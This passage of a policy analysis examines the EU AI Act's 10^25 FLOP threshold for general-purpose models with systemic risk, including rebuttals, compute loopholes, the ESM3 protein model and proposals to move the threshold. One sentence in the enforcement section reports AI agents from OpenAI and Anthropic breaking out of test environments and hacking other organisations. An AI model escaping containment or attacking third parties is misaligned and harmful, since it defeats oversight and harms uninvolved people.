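A provider could hold the Commission to this, since EU courts generally expect it to follow its own guidelines or justify departing from them. The Commission could answer that guidelines cannot lower a standard set by the Act, and that a provider must still "demonstrate" its conclusion. The Act's wording favours the Commission, but this stricter reading would make a rebuttal before training nearly impossible, because a forecast can cast serious doubt on a presumption but can hardly prove what a future model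 will be unable to do. The "high degree of plausibility" test from the ByteDance case does not settle which reading is right, because the General Court designed it for a stage after which an investigation could follow.

Another difficulty is that the word "and" in Article 52(3), read literally, requires the Commission to reject arguments only if they are both poorly substantiated and fail to prove the provider's case. The Act does not cover arguments that are well substantiated but fall short of proof. A provider would argue that the Commission may accept them, but the Commission would probably treat them as having failed.

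### Capabilities and risks

Article 51(2) presumes only that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, but under Article 52(2) the provider must show that the model does not present systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

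Read alone, *Article 51* of the AI Act makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification. Article 52(2) seems to assume that the provider admits to having them, since it applies "although" the model meets that requirement. On that reading, it is hard to see where a provider could deny that its model is so capable. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, however, the European Commission says that a provider can argue either that its model does not match the most advanced ones or that it presents no systemic risk "for other reasons". The first argument works because a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities cannot exist without them.

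*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) offers a competing reading, in which a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. A provider could build on this to argue that the Commission has to prove the risk, because the presumption covers only capabilities. However, Recital 112 of the Act describes a model that meets the threshold as presumed to have systemic risk, not just high-impact capabilities. A recital cannot override an article, but Article 52 also puts the burden on the provider.

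The dispute matters most for a model that is as capable as the best models but supposedly harmless. Its provider cannot rely on safeguards. Selling the model to only a few customers may not help either, because Article 52(2) refers to the model's characteristics, not to how the provider sells it. It is hard to think of a leading general-purpose model whose provider could win on the remaining grounds, so most rebuttals will probably have to be about capabilities.

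### No clear way out after a rejection

A model that is among the most advanced in the world when its provider notifies the Commission of it can look ordinary two years later. Article 52(5) allows requests for reassessment, based on new reasons, only for models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4). It does not mention models that entered the class by crossing the compute threshold, which is the more common route.

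On a strict reading, models classified as posing systemic risk because of their training compute keep that status until the Commission raises the threshold, since their compute can never fall and providers can present arguments only with the notification. This would treat them worse than designated models for no obvious reason. The Commission's guidelines add to the imbalance by explaining how it can reverse a decision to accept a provider's arguments, but not a decision to reject them.

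On a more generous reading of the definition, high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, so an old model eventually stops having them as newer models improve. Its provider could then ask the Commission to withdraw the earlier rejection because of new facts, and could go to court if the Commission refused. This reading fits the purpose of the classification better, but the provider would still have to overcome the presumption without a dedicated procedure. The DMA avoids this problem by requiring regular reviews of every gatekeeper.

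### A translation model just above the line

Suppose a company plans a dense language model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, mainly for translation. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% above the threshold. The company must notify the Commission before training starts, and the extra duties will apply once the run is about five-sixths complete.

The best argument for the provider of a narrow model may be that the model is not general-purpose, which does not depend on Article 52. The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, and the Commission's example of a model outside that class is one that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech. A model that could only translate would be excluded for the same reason. The Facebook Marketplace ruling also suggests that the Commission might have to prove that a model is general-purpose.

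However, a language model of this size would probably also summarise documents and answer questions, in which case the company would need a rebuttal. It could present forecasts that the model will translate well but trail far behind the leading models in coding, mathematics and science. Similar comparisons with larger rivals worked for Edge and iMessage. The small excess over the threshold would help, as would the Commission's view that having high-impact capabilities is equivalent to being among the most advanced models, which suggests a comparison of overall ability. If excellence at one task were enough, the company could lose because of the model's translation ability alone.

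The company would have a strong case if it could show test results from the finished model, but before training it has only forecasts. The guidelines also don't specify which benchmarks to use or how large a gap is enough. The company could submit real results when it responds to a draft rejection, but it is unclear whether the Commission would have to consider evidence that did not exist at notification. ByteDance could not rely on some evidence because it presented it too late, but it could have filed that evidence earlier.

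Narrow abilities can also be harmful. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins, although its training took only about 10^24 FLOP. A company would find it harder to contest systemic-risk status for a model specialised in biology than for one specialised in translation.

### Practice since August 2026

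The Commission has been able to accept or reject rebuttals since 2 August 2025, and it gained the power to fine providers a year later. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any provider has filed a rebuttal or that the Commission has decided one. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, but none appears to be public yet.

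The lack of rebuttals is not very surprising. The companies that train the largest models advertise them as the best available and could hardly tell the Commission otherwise. A rebuttal also requires handing over technical details. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an official at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. Smaller companies near the threshold are more likely to attempt a rebuttal, and there may soon be more of them. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

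Enforcement so far has concerned what providers do once they are in the systemic-risk class. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties.

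In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The inquiries concern how the companies handled risks, and neither company is known to dispute that its models belong in the systemic-risk class.

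The first successful rebuttal under the AI Act could go unnoticed. When the Commission decides not to designate a service under the DMA, as it did with iMessage, it publishes its reasons. Article 52 of the AI Act does not require it to publish its decisions on AI models, so if a provider's rebuttal succeeded, its model would be missing from the list of models with systemic risk without any public explanation.

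## Correcting a threshold that catches too many or too few

A rebuttal corrects the result for only one model or service. If the threshold itself is too high or too low, the Commission has to change it or work around it. Companies soon complain when the threshold catches models that pose no systemic risk. But a provider below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, so if the threshold misses models that do pose such a risk, the error can go unnoticed until one of them causes harm.

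### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It believes another 22 took less but cannot be sure. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number is higher now.

Only nine of the 33 estimates carry Epoch AI's "high-precision" label. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and several models are within that factor of the threshold. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Inflection-2 exactly at the threshold. Providers know their own figures, but an outsider would struggle to show that a provider had wrongly failed to notify.

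The list also includes models from different generations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took about 22 times as much. The AI Act presumes that both match or exceed the most advanced models, which stopped being true of GPT-4 long ago.

Every extra model also takes up the Commission's time. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Commission's model evaluation unit at 36 in July. A year earlier, Epoch AI had counted 55 models that were above or possibly above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

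### More capability from less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Estimates of the yearly gain vary, but if efficiency tripled each year, matching GPT-4 a year after its training would take 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is already below the threshold. After two years it would take 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and after three about 8 × 10^23. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, a GPT-4 equivalent would fall below the threshold in about 13 months.

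Whether this counts as an error depends on what the threshold is for. The Act requires comparison with the most advanced models, and by that standard a cheap copy of GPT-4 in 2026 does not belong in the class. If the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, such as real help with building a weapon, the copy is as dangerous as the original and the threshold should fall over time.

Under the Act's own definition, a problem arises only when a model near the frontier uses unusually little compute. One possible case in Epoch AI's tests is Qwen-2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but had benchmark scores that suggested 1.5 × 10^25. The gap is within the method's usual error, so it shows only that models on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold can be hard to tell apart by performance.

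Some techniques save compute in ways that the counting rules don't cover. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model, such as through distillation, can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. The parent model's training usually doesn't count, so a small model with a counted total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25. Enlarging an existing model rather than starting from scratch saves between 20% and 76%, although the original model's compute does count in that case.

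Developers can also use more compute when the model answers a question. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount per answer can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^25. This would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but someone who needs a few very good answers could afford it, and some of the most dangerous uses require only a few.

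Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take this compute into account. That is difficult for a rule that applies before training, because the provider cannot know how much compute its customers will later use for each answer. The estimates of the savings are also rough, since they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Compute as a measure of risk

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made the standard case for using compute, which is that it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They concluded it was the most suitable metric then available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve oversight and further scrutiny.

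Heim also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It still describes compute as the best available proxy, but with more reservations. In data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute predict the next token better. Compute is a weak predictor of average performance across many tasks and a poor one for any single task. Erben, Negele and colleagues say the link between capability and compute in the main training run has weakened as developers rely more on later training, synthetic data and longer reasoning when a model is used.

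Training compute can be estimated more reliably than it can be used to predict a model's capabilities. For Llama 3.1 405B, a simple formula differs from a detailed calculation by about 6%. Estimates from hardware and from model size generally agree to within a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. Providers and the Commission are more likely to disagree about which operations count than about the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but keep some operations out of the count.

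The link between capability and risk is even weaker. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that factors other than capability affect a model's risk. Cohere has an interest in the answer because it develops AI models, but Erben and colleagues also say that the relationship between capability and risk is poorly understood. A capability can become less dangerous as society builds defences against it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach.

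These faults are tolerable in a first filter, because the compute for a training run can be estimated in advance, before there is a model to benchmark. But the AI Act's extra duties apply immediately, so a wrong result does more harm than an unnecessary inspection would.

The Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 with five others, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, a study of safety benchmarks and one on a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk. These could supplement compute once a model exists, but they don't remove the need for a measure that works in advance.

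### Moving the line or going around it

Under the DMA, the Commission cannot change the user and turnover thresholds by itself, but Article 3(8) lets it designate a company below them after a market investigation. It considers features such as network effects, data advantages and how hard it is for users to leave. It used this power in April 2024 for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had 11 times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The investigation took almost eight months, and the Commission had to make the case itself, without a presumption.

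The DSA has no such route for platforms below 45 million recipients. Article 33(2) only requires the Commission to reset the number to 10% of the EU's population when that population has changed by at least 5% since 2020 or the last adjustment. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so the first adjustment would come if the population rose to roughly 470 million or fell to roughly 425 million. These adjustments are predictable, but they don't depend on whether platforms have become more or less dangerous.

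Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate an individual general-purpose model based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. Under Annex XIII, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

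The Commission can start this process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The panel's members took office only in June 2026. At their November meeting, they discussed the scope of their first work, which includes chemical and biological risks, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### ESM3, a model that raising or lowering the number won't reach

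ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These ratings are subjective, and the paper also cites researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger.

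Article 52(4) lets the Commission use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model as posing systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose, and ESM3 probably isn't. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the class. Annex XIII would otherwise seem to suit ESM3, since it names biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output, and the Act's preamble mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk.

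*The Case for ESM3* therefore concludes that the Act does not currently regulate the model in any meaningful way. It proposes that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, so that a wide range of tasks within biology is enough, and then designate ESM3. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support, because it treats a model with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as showing significant generality. The Commission would be wise to revise its guidelines first, because EvolutionaryScale could otherwise cite them against it in court. It would also have to show that ESM3, which cannot write a sentence, has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

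The paper's compute figure may also be wrong. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and can be downloaded by anyone. With the 771 billion training tokens the paper reports, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's service. If so, the downloadable version, which the paper presents as the greatest concern, falls below the guidelines' compute threshold as well as failing the language test.

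Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 FLOP would bring in many ordinary language models and still leave ESM3 out, as long as ESM3 does not count as general-purpose. The paper's more thorough remedy is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That amendment would need a full legislative procedure.

### The dispute over raising the number

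Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has such a mechanism, so presumably they wanted a more workable one. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to handle the question separately from its wider simplification of digital law.

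Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that a regulator could examine properly. On Epoch AI's list of 33 models, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, although eight models have no numerical estimate. Both of Mistral's models would leave the class. The list includes no German developers.

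The relief for the Commission might be brief. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. On the middle projection, the new threshold would catch more models by 2027 than Erben and colleagues wanted.

Raising the threshold would also shift the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission for some models. At present, the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must rebut the presumption. If the threshold were 10^26, the Commission would have to designate that model under Annex XIII and supply the evidence. This is sensible for models that are plainly out of date, and it would give older models a way out of the classification, which Article 52 does not clearly provide. It is riskier for efficient new models,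 because the Commission would first have to notice them.

In early 2026 the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). According to the same note, the Commission moved work on systemic-risk criteria down the list, which is awkward because a higher threshold would make it depend more on those criteria. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite calls from experts and governments. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a delegated act, and the threshold remained 10^25.

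California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must meet the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The revenue test exempts small companies from these duties without anyone having to assess their models, so it also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model. The law gives developers no way to rebut their classification. A state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

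Providers plan well ahead, so they need some warning of any change. Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Based on Grok-3, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025. If the largest runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's middle scenario, it would have reached about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. This threshold would rise with the largest training runs, but a provider's status would depend on a rival's run, and few companies publish how much compute they use.

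Companies can adapt to a higher threshold more easily than to a lower one. A company that planned for the extra duties loses little if they no longer apply, whereas a lower threshold could impose them on a model that customers already use. The Commission could announce increases a year or more ahead so that providers can plan, and use Annex XIII to designate capable models below the new threshold. It would need enough staff to find those models, and it would have to settle the criteria it has put off.
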